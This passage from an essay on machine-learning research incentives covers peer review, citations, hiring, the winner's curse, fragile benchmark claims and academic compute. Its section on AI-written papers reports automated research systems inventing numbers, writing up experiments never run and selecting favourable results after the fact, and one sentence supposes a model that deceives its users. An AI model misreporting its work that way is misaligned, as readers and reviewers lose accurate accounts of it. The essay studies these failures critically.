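| Interpretability and model analysis | 25.3% | 51.8% | 45.3% |
| Theory | 3.8% | 56.9% | 46.5% |
| Reproduction of earlier work | 2.1% | 66.3% | 46.5% |
| Survey | 1.6% | 44.4% | 47.0% |

These rates cover the 3,847 directly submitted papers that went through the full review. They include acceptances to *Findings*, a companion publication for sound papers not selected for the main programme.

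Reviewers did not favour engineering papers. Based on the figures in the table, these made up about 61% of accepted papers, almost exactly their share of submissions. Most accepted papers were about improving methods because most submissions were, so a count of accepted papers alone could wrongly suggest that the conference rewarded such work.

Interpretability papers were accepted somewhat more often than average, even outside the track dedicated to the subject. In the other tracks, the acceptance rate was 51.6% for papers with an interpretability contribution and 45.2% for those without one. The organisers didn't push interpretability into *Findings* either, since 24% of direct submissions to the interpretability track reached the main conference, compared with 21% across all tracks.

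These figures count against the strong form of Hubinger's claim, at least for language research in 2023, because they should look quite different if reviewers routinely rejected explanatory work for not setting a record. But ACL had tried to help such work by telling reviewers not to reject papers merely for falling short of the state of the art. It also matched papers with reviewers by type of contribution, and about 85% of reviews came from people who had said they were interested in the type they were reviewing. Rogers and colleagues say they can't tell how much the matching helped and how much the field's interests had changed anyway.

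The acceptance figures also cover only papers that researchers chose to submit. If researchers expect a hostile reception for explanatory work, they may submit it only when their results are unusually good, and the high acceptance rate would then hide the discouragement. Many papers with an interpretability contribution may also have offered a new method, and reviewers may have liked the combination. So we can't tell from the figures how a paper that offered only an explanation would do.

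The table also doesn't show whether records matter within engineering. The average acceptance rate of 46.7% could combine a high rate for papers that beat the best score with a low rate for papers that don't. Complaints to the conference provide some evidence. Authors could flag reviews for specific faults, and they flagged 12.9% of all reviews. The most common complaint, made about 678 reviews (5.4% of all reviews), was that the reviewer had relied on shortcuts such as "not novel", "not surprising", "too simple" or "not SOTA".

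That is a small share of reviews, but each paper had about three, so the complaints affected one reviewed paper in six if no paper had more than one review that drew a complaint. Rogers and colleagues combined the four shortcuts in one category, so the number about records alone must be lower, unless many authors didn't complain. Authors are also more likely to object to a negative review, fair or not, and comments from area chairs suggested that many complaints weren't fully justified. The complaints support Raffel and the other critics of reviewing in that reviewers still seem to use the shortcut about records even where organisers forbid it, but they don't show how it affects acceptance.

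### How to isolate the effect of a record

Researchers could study this question further using ICLR's archive. They would have to read a large sample of submissions and note whether each one claims a record, by what margin, and whether it mainly aims to improve a method or explain one. They could then compare acceptance rates for papers from the same year and topic, with similar experiments and equally well-known authors. This would be much better than counting claims in accepted papers. However, a good idea may produce a record and also impress reviewers for other reasons, so a higher acceptance rate for record-claiming papers would not prove that reviewers reward the record itself.

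Comparing papers that narrowly beat a record with papers that narrowly miss it could help show whether reviewers reward the record itself. A method that beats the previous best by 0.1 points is probably about as good as one that falls short by 0.1, so if acceptance rates jump at the old record, reviewers are probably responding to the record. However, authors know what score they need to beat. They can keep adjusting a method until it passes, or give up and never submit, so the papers that just missed would be few and unrepresentative. A cleaner comparison would use papers whose results were beaten by a rival after the submission deadline. The paper hasn't changed, but a reviewer who has seen the rival's result knows that the paper no longer holds the record.

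An experiment would be even more convincing. Reviewers who had agreed to take part would each receive one of two versions of a paper, chosen at random. The versions would differ only in whether the method scored slightly above or slightly below the best existing result. The difference in ratings would be the effect of beating the record.

Testing Hubinger's claim would take a second pair of papers. Both would give the same explanation of how an existing model works, but one would also use it to achieve a small benchmark gain. Reviewers could reasonably prefer that paper somewhat, because the gain is evidence that the explanation is useful. If they dismissed the other paper as no contribution at all, they would be demanding a benchmark gain from work that has a different purpose.

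### Citations

An accepted paper earns more credit when other researchers cite it. Tran and colleagues compared reviewers' scores with the rate at which papers were later cited. For all papers submitted to ICLR in 2020, the Spearman rank correlation was 0.46, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.17 among papers accepted as posters, the most common form of presentation, and 0.22 among rejected or withdrawn papers. They detected no relationship among the small groups of papers chosen for talks.

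Tran and colleagues conclude that most of the overall correlation comes from acceptance, because papers at the conference get more exposure. If so, any bias in reviewing carries over into citations, since a paper rejected for lacking a benchmark record also loses readers. They may be overstating the effect of acceptance, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores and rejected papers fairly low ones, and such a narrow range tends to weaken the correlation within each group. Some of the accepted papers' lead in citations probably also reflects quality that the reviewers recognised.

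The weak link within each group means that reviewers are poor at predicting which papers other researchers will use. This gives some hope to people doing unfashionable work, because a paper that gets lukewarm reviews can still be widely cited if the conference accepts it. Tran and colleagues didn't separate papers that set records from papers that offer explanations, so their results don't show which kind researchers prefer to cite.

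Birhane and colleagues' sample can't show whether performance attracts citations either, because it consists of highly cited papers. Someone would have to code papers with few citations as well and compare the two groups. Automatic methods could reduce the work. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) presents a scheme for identifying the values that abstracts express. The planned next step was to test whether those values are correlated with citations, funding and seniority.

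Citation counts could favour benchmark papers even if researchers learned more from explanations, so even a clear correlation between benchmark gains and citations would need careful interpretation. Researchers often cite the current record holder because they have to include it in their results table. An explanation that changes how they think about a model might get one citation in the same paper, or none if the idea has become common knowledge. On the other hand, a useful finding about a popular model could keep collecting citations long after someone has beaten the record from the same year.

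### Jobs and promotion

None of these studies tracks authors into the job market, so for hiring we have to rely on insiders' accounts. Raffel wrote his essay just after serving on a graduate admissions committee for the first time. Many applicants had already published several papers at top conferences, and he found it tempting to prefer them because they might start producing papers soon after they arrived. He thinks this has persuaded applicants that they need publications before they begin a doctorate.

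According to Raffel, faculty hiring committees also judge applicants by how many papers they have published and where, though letters of recommendation, citation counts and the quality of the papers weigh heavily too. He adds that the standard ranking of computer science departments uses only accepted papers. Managers at Google Brain sent an email after each conference's decisions to celebrate the number of papers accepted. He imagines that committees use similar rules of thumb for tenure and funding, but he had less experience of those decisions.

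Raffel describes committees counting papers, and he doesn't claim that they look for benchmark records. If he is right, a benchmark gain helps a candidate mainly by getting a paper accepted, and an explanatory paper at the same conference would count just as much. The ACL figures suggest that explanatory papers can get accepted, at least in language research.

Counting papers could still put understanding-focused research at a disadvantage if it takes longer, though some analyses of existing models are quick. As an invented example, suppose a researcher can write either three engineering papers or two interpretability papers a year. At ACL's 2023 acceptance rates, she could expect about 1.4 acceptances a year from engineering and 1.0 from interpretability, even though reviewers slightly prefer interpretability papers. A committee that counts papers would favour whatever kind of work produces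 them fastest, even if its members had no view about benchmarks.

Better evidence would have to come from hiring decisions. A department could compare the applicants it shortlisted with those it turned down, and check whether applicants who wrote explanatory papers did worse than those who wrote benchmark papers and had similar publication counts and letters. It would also have to account for teaching demand, because a department that wants to teach a popular subject may hire in that subject whatever it thinks of benchmark records. Individual supervisors also have some freedom to ignore publication counts. Raffel has hired students who had no first-author publications, and he thinks the only meaningful way to judge researchers is to read their papers.

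## What do these incentives do to the papers that get published?

Judging researchers by reading their papers works only if the papers are accurate about how well a method works and why. Rewarding researchers for papers and scores could make the papers less accurate, even if every author is honest. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws on two older models of how this can happen.

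The economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom published the first in 1991. It concerns a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Suppose a researcher spends *b* hours a week raising a benchmark score and *u* hours finding out why her method works. An hour on the benchmark earns her *p* units of academic credit and an hour on understanding earns her *q*. Working also has a cost *C*, which depends only on her total hours. She chooses *b* and *u* to make this as large as possible:

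*pb* + *qu* − *C*(*b* + *u*)

An hour on either task tires her equally, so if *p* is larger than *q*, she does best to spend all her time on the benchmark, which leaves *u* at zero. She has a reason to do both only if *p* equals *q*. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, people also do some work out of interest, and a bonus for the measured task can draw them away from that work. An employer may therefore do better to pay a fixed wage than to reward the part of the job that is easy to measure. One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores and who may neglect whatever the tests leave out.

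ACL's reviewers accepted interpretability papers slightly more often than others in 2023, so the incentives don't seem to keep explanatory papers as a whole from being published. They are more likely to affect the work inside a paper. Reviewers can see a results table at once, but they can't easily see how many settings the authors tried first or whether they tested their explanation. Careful work on either earns little credit, so authors will probably do less of it than their readers would like.

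The researcher in this model deliberately follows the rewards, but careless methods can spread even when nobody does. In a simulation that Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath published in 2016, laboratories test hypotheses with different levels of effort. More effort produces fewer false positives, but each study takes longer, so the laboratory publishes less. From time to time an old laboratory closes and a new one opens, copying the methods of a productive laboratory with small random changes. No laboratory cheats or changes its methods to get ahead, but careless methods spread because the laboratories that use them publish more and so are copied more often. Replicating earlier studies slowed the spread but didn't stop it.

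The result depends on the assumption that careful laboratories publish less and get no other reward for their care. This seems plausible for machine learning, where students learn their habits from supervisors who got jobs by publishing. But bad methods may not last as long in machine learning, because anyone can download a public benchmark and check a finding, which is harder with most psychology experiments.

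### The best of twenty tries

Honest researchers can also publish inflated scores just by reporting their best result. Suppose a team tries 20 variants of a method, all equally good, and luck shifts each measured score up or down with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The team reports the variant that scores highest. If the luck follows a bell curve, the largest of 20 draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the reported score will be about 0.9 points too high. In general,

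average best score = true score + *m*ₙ × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and *m*ₙ is the average largest value among *n* draws from a standard bell curve.

| Variants tried | *m*ₙ | Average excess when σ is 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.3 |

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, gives the usual definition as the gap between the selected option's estimated value and its true mean. If 20 teams try one variant each and only the luckiest submits a paper, the published score will be just as inflated as if one team had made all 20 attempts, although no team did anything wrong.

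Half a point of noise is realistic, because if a model gets 80% of 6,400 test examples right, the choice of examples alone gives its score a standard error of 0.5 points. When the luck comes from the test examples, the winning variant has no real advantage and will lose its lead on new data. When the luck comes from training, for example from the random weights a network starts with, the winning model may be better than the other variants, and a company would be right to use it. But the method is no better, and another team that trains a model the same way should expect an average result.

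When authors try 20 variants of their own method but run the rival once, or copy its score from an old paper, they can report a lead of nearly a point over an equally good method. If the rival also got 20 attempts, both scores would be about 0.9 points too high, and the excess wouldn't distort the comparison.

Comparisons with weak or badly tuned baselines seem to have been a bigger problem in practice than repeated use of the same test set. In *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues reviewed 107 papers that had re-examined evaluations across machine learning. They report that such comparisons had misled researchers in one subfield after another, but that a decade of test-set reuse had caused little or no overfitting on several popular benchmarks, including ImageNet, and in more than 100 contests on the website Kaggle. This fits the ImageNet re-test, in which the models kept nearly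 the same order. One likely reason is that similar models get mostly the same examples right, so their scores rise and fall together and a model is less likely to come out ahead by luck.

### Gains that shrank on re-testing

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) describes four bad habits in the field's papers, including failing to identify where a gain came from. Its main example comes from language modelling. Melis and colleagues re-tested a series of published improvements that other researchers had attributed to new architectures. They found that the gains came from better hyperparameter tuning, which means adjusting settings, such as the learning rate, that researchers choose before training. When they tuned every model equally well, the best was a plain LSTM, a design that had hardly changed since 1997.

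D. Sculley and three co-authors made a related complaint the same year in a short position paper, *Winner's Curse?*, arguing that rigour might not have kept up with the pace of results and giving examples where this had slowed progress. *Show Your Work* (2019) repeated the warning that more tuning alone can sometimes produce an improvement.

Re-tests in other areas had similar results. Metric learning trains a model to place similar items close together, for example two photographs of the same product. According to Liao and colleagues, when competing methods had the same network and tuning budget, the best ones differed marginally at most. Most of the apparent progress had come from pairing newer methods with better networks and tuning them more. In re-tests of recommender systems, matrix factorization, a method from the days of the Netflix Prize, outperformed all the newer methods once it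 was well tuned.

In image recognition, these effects can be large. In 2018 researchers applied a collection of training tricks to ResNet-50, an existing network, and raised its ImageNet accuracy by four percentage points, which put it ahead of newer designs such as SE-ResNeXt-50. The newer designs might have regained the lead with the same tricks, so the result doesn't show that they were useless. But when networks are trained differently, a four-point gain from training can easily hide a one-point gain from architecture.

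Discrepancies have been even larger in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Researchers compared three implementations of the same algorithm, TRPO, on a simulated running robot. The best averaged a reward of nearly 2,000 and the next best 500. A new method that earns twice the reward of TRPO in a paper may therefore have outperformed only a poor implementation of it.

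Sometimes a reported gain could come from the scoring alone. Machine-translation papers often report BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one. Authors can change the score by as much as 1.8 points with choices they don't always report, such as whether to convert the text to lower case. On one dataset, the best and second-best systems were only 0.14 points apart.

This is good evidence that published gains have sometimes been illusory, but it doesn't show how often. Researchers tend to re-test a literature when they already suspect it, and a re-test that finds nothing wrong makes a less interesting paper. Lipton and Steinhardt chose their examples partly from their own work, to avoid embarrassing junior researchers, and they call their account of the causes speculation. Authors might also use weak baselines because they lack time, compute or experience with the older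 method. Better incentives would help with some of these problems, but they wouldn't give an author the time or compute to tune ten baselines.

Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that reviewers' demand for technical novelty could encourage authors to present several modifications at once and leave out the ablation study, which removes them one at a time to see which ones matter. Suppose one paper reports a simple idea that works and two that don't, and another combines all three and gets the same improvement. Readers learn more from the first, but a reviewer may prefer the second because it looks like more work, even though its authors did less by not testing the ideas separately.

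The other three habits affect explanations more than scores. Authors present speculation as explanation, use mathematics to impress, and choose terms that suggest more than they have shown. For example, the paper that introduced batch normalization, a widely used training technique, said that it works by reducing "internal covariate shift" but never made clear how to measure this shift. Later work suggested that the explanation might be wrong, but by then other authors had described it as well known. When Lipton was a student, an experienced colleague told him that one of his papers needed more equations because reviewers find them convincing.

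The field could reward explanations and still get bad ones. A researcher who looks at 20 circuits and publishes the one with the neatest story is selecting results in the same way as one who publishes the best of 20 scores. A false explanation is often harder to expose than a false score, because another team can check a score by running the model again, but someone has to work out what an explanation predicts before anyone can test it.

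Lipton and Steinhardt also consider the opposite worry, that demanding cleaner evidence can delay important results. The AlexNet paper introduced several techniques without ablation studies, and some later turned out to be unnecessary. But its result was so large, and its experiments so expensive, that waiting for cleaner evidence might not have been worth the delay. This is a good defence of a ten-point improvement but a poor one of a half-point record, which could disappear entirely with a better-tuned baseline.

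### When a lead depends on a few tasks

A paper can report accurate scores and still claim more than they support. Many authors claim state-of-the-art results in their abstracts, and when a benchmark combines several tasks, the phrase usually means the highest average score. Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, argues that readers take it to mean more. They may assume that the lead is meaningfully large, that the model wins on most tasks, and that it would still lead if the benchmark left out a few of them.

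Oh turns each assumption into a test. Suppose model A leads model B on average across a set of tasks, where A's lead on a task is negative if B does better. The first test divides A's average lead by the standard deviation of its leads on the individual tasks, which gives an effect size called Cohen's *d*. The second is the share of tasks A wins. The third is the breakdown point, the smallest share of tasks whose removal would erase A's average lead. A comparison is "fragile" if it fails any of the three tests, and a result exactly at the threshold counts as a failure.

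Suppose A beats B by 10 points on one of five tasks and loses the other four by 1 point each. A's average lead is (10 − 4) / 5 = 1.2 points, so it ranks above B.

| Test | Fails at | Result for A |
|---|---|---|
| Effect size | 0.2 or less | 0.24, passes |
| Share of tasks won | 60% or less | 20%, fails |
| Breakdown point | 20% or less | 20%, fails |

Without the one task it does well on, A trails B by a point. A paper could truthfully say that A has the highest average, but someone who needs a model for one of the other four tasks should choose B.

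Oh applied the tests to ten public leaderboards, comparing every pair among the top 20 models (14 on two of them). The share of fragile comparisons was lowest, at 39%, on a version of MMLU, a language-model benchmark with questions on 57 subjects. It was between 42% and 46% on leaderboards for other language tasks, speech recognition and models that handle both images and text, and 54% on one for video generation. It ranged from 58% to 61% on the three leaderboards for tables of data, and was 62% and 75% on the two for forecasting time series. Based on these rates, about 52% of the 1,702 comparisons were fragile.

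Several of the ten leaderboards are closely related. Three are parts of a single benchmark, TabArena, and the two forecasting leaderboards use the same models and datasets. The forecasting leaderboards differ only in whether they average the errors or the squared errors, and squaring makes one very bad forecast count for much more. That choice alone accounts for the difference between 62% and 75%.

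The thresholds are fairly lenient, but a pair counts as fragile if it fails any one test, so the combined rate is higher than the rate for each test. On MMLU, 23% of pairs failed on effect size, 34% on tasks won and 35% on the breakdown point. Relaxing the tasks-won test to a bare majority lowered the overall rate only from 39% to 35%. Fragility was most common near the top, at 53% among the ten best models compared with 20% among the best 60. Authors claim records there, though we would expect close results at the top of any competition.

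A fragile lead can still be real. Oh's tests measure how evenly a lead is spread across tasks, which is why using more of MMLU's subjects didn't reduce fragility. A test for flukes could instead multiply Oh's effect size by the square root of the number of tasks, so that a small but real lead becomes easier to detect as tasks are added. A standard significance test found a difference in 75% of the MMLU pairs, far more than would be possible if every fragile lead were a fluke. A lead of almost exactly 0.1 points on every task would easily pass all three of Oh's tests, even though the gain is trivial.

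We also can't tell from the study whether incentives caused the fragility. Oh suspects that pressure to publish rewards bold claims, but he acknowledges that he didn't explain why some leaderboards are more fragile than others. The top models on a leaderboard would often have different strengths even if nobody got credit for ranking first. Oh also compared leaderboard entries without checking what their developers had claimed in papers. His figures show how little we can conclude from a ranking, and incentives play a role when authors who know this still claim that their model is better overall.

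### Choosing which score to show

Chatbot Arena provides more direct evidence of developers choosing their best result. On this website, people compare two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to rate each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) used public records and data they had collected from the site to show that the Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4. Singh and colleagues found no academic laboratory doing the same during that period.

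They also tested the effect of multiple entries by submitting two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the Arena that they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. Both scores had margins of error of around 20 points, so we would expect a gap like this from chance. Still, a developer who could publish the higher score would have gained four places without having a better model. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between, but one of those versions may really have been better.

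The paper uses a simulation to estimate the benefit of testing many versions, but its figures are inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Any such figure depends on how much the versions are assumed to differ. The private entries establish that some developers could choose from many results, but not how much of the published rating of Meta or any other developer came from luck.

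Developers can also train for the test. Singh and colleagues trained a model on data in which 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples were Arena conversations. Increasing the share from 0% to 70% raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built to resemble the Arena, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but improved its performance on other tasks only a little. Because the experiment was controlled, it is good evidence that a model can get much better at pleasing the Arena's voters without getting much better in general.

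Most of the team worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the Arena and had complained that the site showed its models too rarely. They disclose this, and others could repeat their simple test with identical copies. The findings are mainly about companies seeking publicity rather than academics seeking jobs. But researchers cite Arena ratings as evidence of progress, so the selection can affect papers whose authors had no part in it.

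In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) argue that traditional benchmarks are no longer enough for generative models. They describe evaluation as "at a crisis point", partly because a model can now give almost any answer and often none is clearly correct. They see well-run competitions as the best standard, so Sculley's response to the winner's curse is to measure performance more carefully.

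### When AI writes and reviews the papers

AI research agents can now run experiments and write them up, which makes it much easier to try many variants and submit whatever looks best. Liu and colleagues model what happens if reviewers also start to take shortcuts. In their model, authors choose between exploratory research and research designed to get accepted. Reviewers choose between assessing papers carefully and relying on signals that are easy to check, such as a familiar structure or an AI system's opinion. Both groups drift towards whichever option currently rewards them more.

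In their main example, careful reviewers accept 65% of exploratory papers and 45% of acceptance-oriented ones, and reviewers who rely on cheap signals do the reverse. An accepted paper is worth 1 unit to its author. An exploratory paper costs 0.2 units to produce and an acceptance-oriented one 0.1. If *y* is the share of reviews that rely on cheap signals, the advantage of acceptance-oriented work is

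−0.1 + 0.4*y*

This becomes positive once *y* passes 25%, so authors start to switch while three-quarters of reviews are still careful. Reviewers prefer shortcuts once more than half of authors write acceptance-oriented papers, because such papers add to their workload. Depending on where it starts and how quickly each group adapts, the community settles into one of two stable states. In one, authors explore and reviewers check carefully. In the other, authors write for acceptance and reviewers take shortcuts. Reviewers accept 65% of papers in both states, so a count of publications would show no difference.

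Whether there is a scientific loss in the model depends on how much acceptance-oriented papers are assumed to be worth. If an accepted one is worth 0.6 times as much as an exploratory paper, the value per submission falls from 0.65 to 0.39. If it is worth 1.2 times as much, the value rises to 0.78, even though everyone behaves the same way. Liu and colleagues say their inputs are illustrative and don't present the result as a forecast for any conference. The model helps explain why a bad equilibrium could be hard to leave. In the example, a conference could guarantee recovery by having outside experts carefully assess more than 75% of submissions. That would take a great deal of expert work at a conference like ICLR, which had 19,525 submissions in 2026.

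Liu and colleagues also cite experiments on the tools. Beel and colleagues tested an automated research system called the AI Scientist and found that coding errors caused five of its 12 proposed experiments to fail. Four of the seven papers it produced contained wrong or invented numbers. In another study, AI agents wrote papers about experiments they had never run, and AI reviewing systems accepted up to 82% of them. These results show that automated research systems and AI reviewers can both fail, but the second study set out to fool the reviewers. Neither study measured whether authors and reviewers at a real conference lead each other to take shortcuts.

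The closest study to the best-of-20 problem is Luo and colleagues' audit of two automated research systems. They found that the systems could choose favourable benchmarks or select results after the fact, and that the finished paper might show little sign of it. On a set of cases built for the audit, an auditor given only the paper classified 53.7% correctly, compared with 81.5% when it also had records of how the system had done the work.

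## Can researchers without large compute do this work?

Even if reviewers rewarded careful explanations, researchers would still need compute to produce them. Olah hoped that people with little compute could stay relevant by studying existing models. It is now much clearer than in 2019 that most researchers can't train a leading model. Whether they can study one depends on its size, who holds the weights and what they want to know.

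### The gap between companies and universities

Ahmed and Wahed drew attention in 2020 to the difference in compute between companies and universities. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, measured its effect on 650 notable models. Of the quarter of models that used the most training compute for their time, university laboratories produced about 65% in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, companies working alone produced about 81%.

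Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 95 notable models from 2025. Companies made 87 of them, companies and universities together made five, and a university alone made one. Epoch AI chooses the models by hand, partly for setting records or attracting citations, so a small model that a university built to test an idea would rarely qualify. A fuller list would probably still not show universities training the largest models.

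Most academics work with far less hardware. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, asked 50 academic researchers what they could use for a single project. They typically had four GPUs (the graphics chips most researchers use to train and run models) for days at a time. Some had to wait two or three days to get any, and 85% had no budget for renting computers online. One professor's college had no shared cluster, only a desktop machine with four GPUs.

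Khandelwal and colleagues' sample was small, and they recruited it through social media and word of mouth. But *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also found a median of four GPUs among papers on large general-purpose models that eight conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. Actual use was probably somewhat higher. Only about a sixth of the papers gave a number, and when Hao and colleagues compared 140 papers with reports from their first authors, 46% of those authors had used more GPUs than the paper mentioned.

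Research groups that worked with companies already had an advantage on benchmarks before today's language models. In *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021) traced about 2,000 results on 25 benchmarks to the communities of researchers behind them. Communities that lasted, spanned several institutions and included both universities and companies were more likely to improve on the best score. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, summarise the study as finding that American or Asian universities working with companies such as Google or Facebook dominated the records.

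This is a correlation, and companies may simply have picked the strongest academics as partners. Companies also bring data and engineers, not just compute. Still, a university researcher who wanted to set records had good reason to partner with one. But researchers can't always publish or share the results of work done on a company's machines, according to the US workshop report *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024).

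### What it costs to look inside

Studying a finished language model can take far less computation than training one. As a rule of thumb, running a model with *N* parameters on one token (a word or piece of a word) takes about 2*N* arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Training takes about 6*N* per token, because it also involves calculating how to adjust every parameter.

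Suppose a researcher wants to record the activity of an 8-billion-parameter model as it reads a billion tokens. This takes about

2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ = 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, its leading model in 2023. That is about 1.25 million times as many as the recording needs. Khandelwal and colleagues give the peak speed of an A100, a GPU common in universities, as 310 trillion operations a second. At 40% of that speed, four A100s would finish the recording in about nine hours and the training run in nearly 1,300 years.

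The comparison slightly overstates the gap in compute between training and analysis, because the researcher is studying a much smaller model than GPT-4. But if the developer trained the 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, that training still took 45,000 times as many operations as the recording.

Storing the results can be harder than computing them. A typical model of this size has 32 layers, and each layer represents each token with 4,096 numbers. At two bytes per number, a billion tokens take up about 8 terabytes for one layer and 262 terabytes for all of them. A small group will usually save the numbers from only one layer, or analyse them as the model produces them without saving them.

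The researcher also has to fit the model into memory. Developers usually store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, but the researcher can round it to four bits to save space.

| Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | 80 GB GPUs needed | Memory at 4 bits | 80 GB GPUs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 1 | 4 GB | 1 |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 25 | 500 GB | 7 |

The smaller model fits on a desktop card with 24 GB of memory, which cost about $1,300 in 2024. The 25 A100s for the larger one would have cost $475,000 that year, not including the computers to hold them. The larger model would also have to run across at least four ordinary eight-GPU machines, and 41% of the academics in the 2024 survey said their institution's cluster couldn't run a job across several machines. Rounding the weights saves a lot of memory, but the researcher is then studying a slightly different model.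 Some very large models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, which reduces computation, but all of them must still be kept in memory.

### When analysis stops being cheap

A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. Many researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the recorded activity of one layer of a model. It learns to express that activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. Researchers hope each feature will stand for one recognisable thing.

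If the layer has *d* numbers and the autoencoder has *m* features, the autoencoder has about 2*dm* weights. Training it on *T* tokens takes roughly

6 × 2*dm* × *T* operations

With 4,096 numbers, 16,384 features and a billion tokens, training the autoencoder takes about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations, a twentieth of the compute needed to record the activity. With a million features, it takes about 4.9 × 10¹⁹ operations, three times the compute for recording, and the autoencoder has slightly more weights than the model it is meant to explain. Training one of that size at three places in each of the 32 layers would take four A100s about 110 days. A narrow question about one layer may therefore take an afternoon, but mapping the whole model can occupy a university group's hardware for months.

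Gemma Scope shows how much compute a thorough job takes. Google DeepMind released this set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders in 2024 for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. They cover every layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions and some layers of the 27-billion version. Google DeepMind said the work took about 15% as much compute as training the 9-billion model, and stored about 20 pebibytes (more than 20,000 terabytes) of activity. Since that model was trained on 8 trillion tokens, the rule of thumb puts the autoencoders at around 6.5 × 10²² operations. That is about 1/300 of GPT-4's training, but it would take four A100s more than four years.

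Google DeepMind released the autoencoders for free, so a university group can use them without paying to train its own. A group that relies on them is limited to the models DeepMind chose and the features its method found. Researchers also disagree about how much such features have explained.

Research on why training methods work, however, usually requires training new models. Khandelwal and colleagues measured how long this takes on academic hardware. Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, originally took three days to train on 64 GPUs. By combining ways to save time and memory, they could train it on four A100 GPUs in 18 days without changing the training recipe. The 6.9-billion-parameter version would take 170 days.

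To compare two methods fairly, a researcher might train three models with each, because a single run can do well just from a lucky start. With Pythia-1B, the six runs would take 108 days. A student could do this once or twice during a doctorate, but not for every idea.

When few people run such experiments, wrong explanations can last. Khandelwal and colleagues cite CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. Researchers at first credited its success mainly to the contrastive loss, a training rule that rewards the model for telling correct captions from incorrect ones. It took about three years for controlled experiments to show that the rule mattered less than they had thought. Universities are well suited to checking claims like this, but many groups don't try because they assume they can't afford to train anything.

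More hardware wouldn't let outside researchers examine the inner workings of many of the strongest models, because developers restrict access to them. Companies tend to disclose least about their most capable models. Stanford HAI's list for 2025 includes 95 notable models, and developers offered 45 of them only as a service that answers outsiders' queries, so researchers can test how those models behave but can't trace their circuits. Developers also withheld the training code for 80 of the 95, which makes it hard to find out why training produced a particular result.

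### Borrowing models and machines

When companies do release models, academics quickly start using them. Google released BERT, a language model, in 2018. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT or its close relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or about 3% of the conference's papers. By then, researchers had begun to call the study of BERT's behaviour "BERTology". More recently, Hao and colleagues found that researchers used Meta's open-weight Llama models more than any others. These counts don't measure how much research aims to understand models, because researchers also use open weights for other work, such as adapting a model to a new task.

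The best open-weight models have usually been weaker than the best closed ones. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that open models were about a year behind. In October 2025, using an index that combines many benchmarks, it put the average lag at about three months. The two estimates use different methods, so we can't tell from them how fast the gap shrank. If the lag is three months, a researcher who waited for an open model of equal strength would wait less time than the median project in Hao and colleagues' survey took, which was 123 days.

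Two models with equal benchmark scores may work differently inside. If a closed model deceives its users in an unusual way, an open model with the same mathematics score may not, so a researcher studying the open model could miss the problem. A short lag between closed and open models is therefore more reassuring for general questions about how language models work than for the safety of a particular product.

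A few developers release much more than the finished weights. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built the Pythia models for research on training. They range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same data in the same order. For each model, the group published 154 snapshots from different points in training, so outsiders can study how a circuit forms, or compare sizes, without training models themselves. The Allen Institute for AI also publishes the data, code and intermediate snapshots for its OLMo models.

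Researchers who want a fully open model can still study a capable one. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think, with 32 billion parameters, performs about as well on several benchmarks as Grok 4, a closed model nearly 90 times its size. At 16 bits per parameter, OLMo's weights take up 64 GB and fit on one A100. But the comparison doesn't cover every benchmark, and fully open releases are rare. Developers published open-source training code for only four of the 95 notable models of 2025.

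Shared machines can solve the memory problem. The US National Science Foundation funds the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service led by Northeastern University for studying the internals of large open-weight models. The service keeps a model loaded on its own GPUs. A researcher writes a short program on a laptop that specifies which internal values to read or change, then sends it to the server, which runs the model and returns only the values she requested. Many people can use the same copy of the model, so a researcher who needs a very large model for ten minutes doesn't have to buy 25 GPUs.

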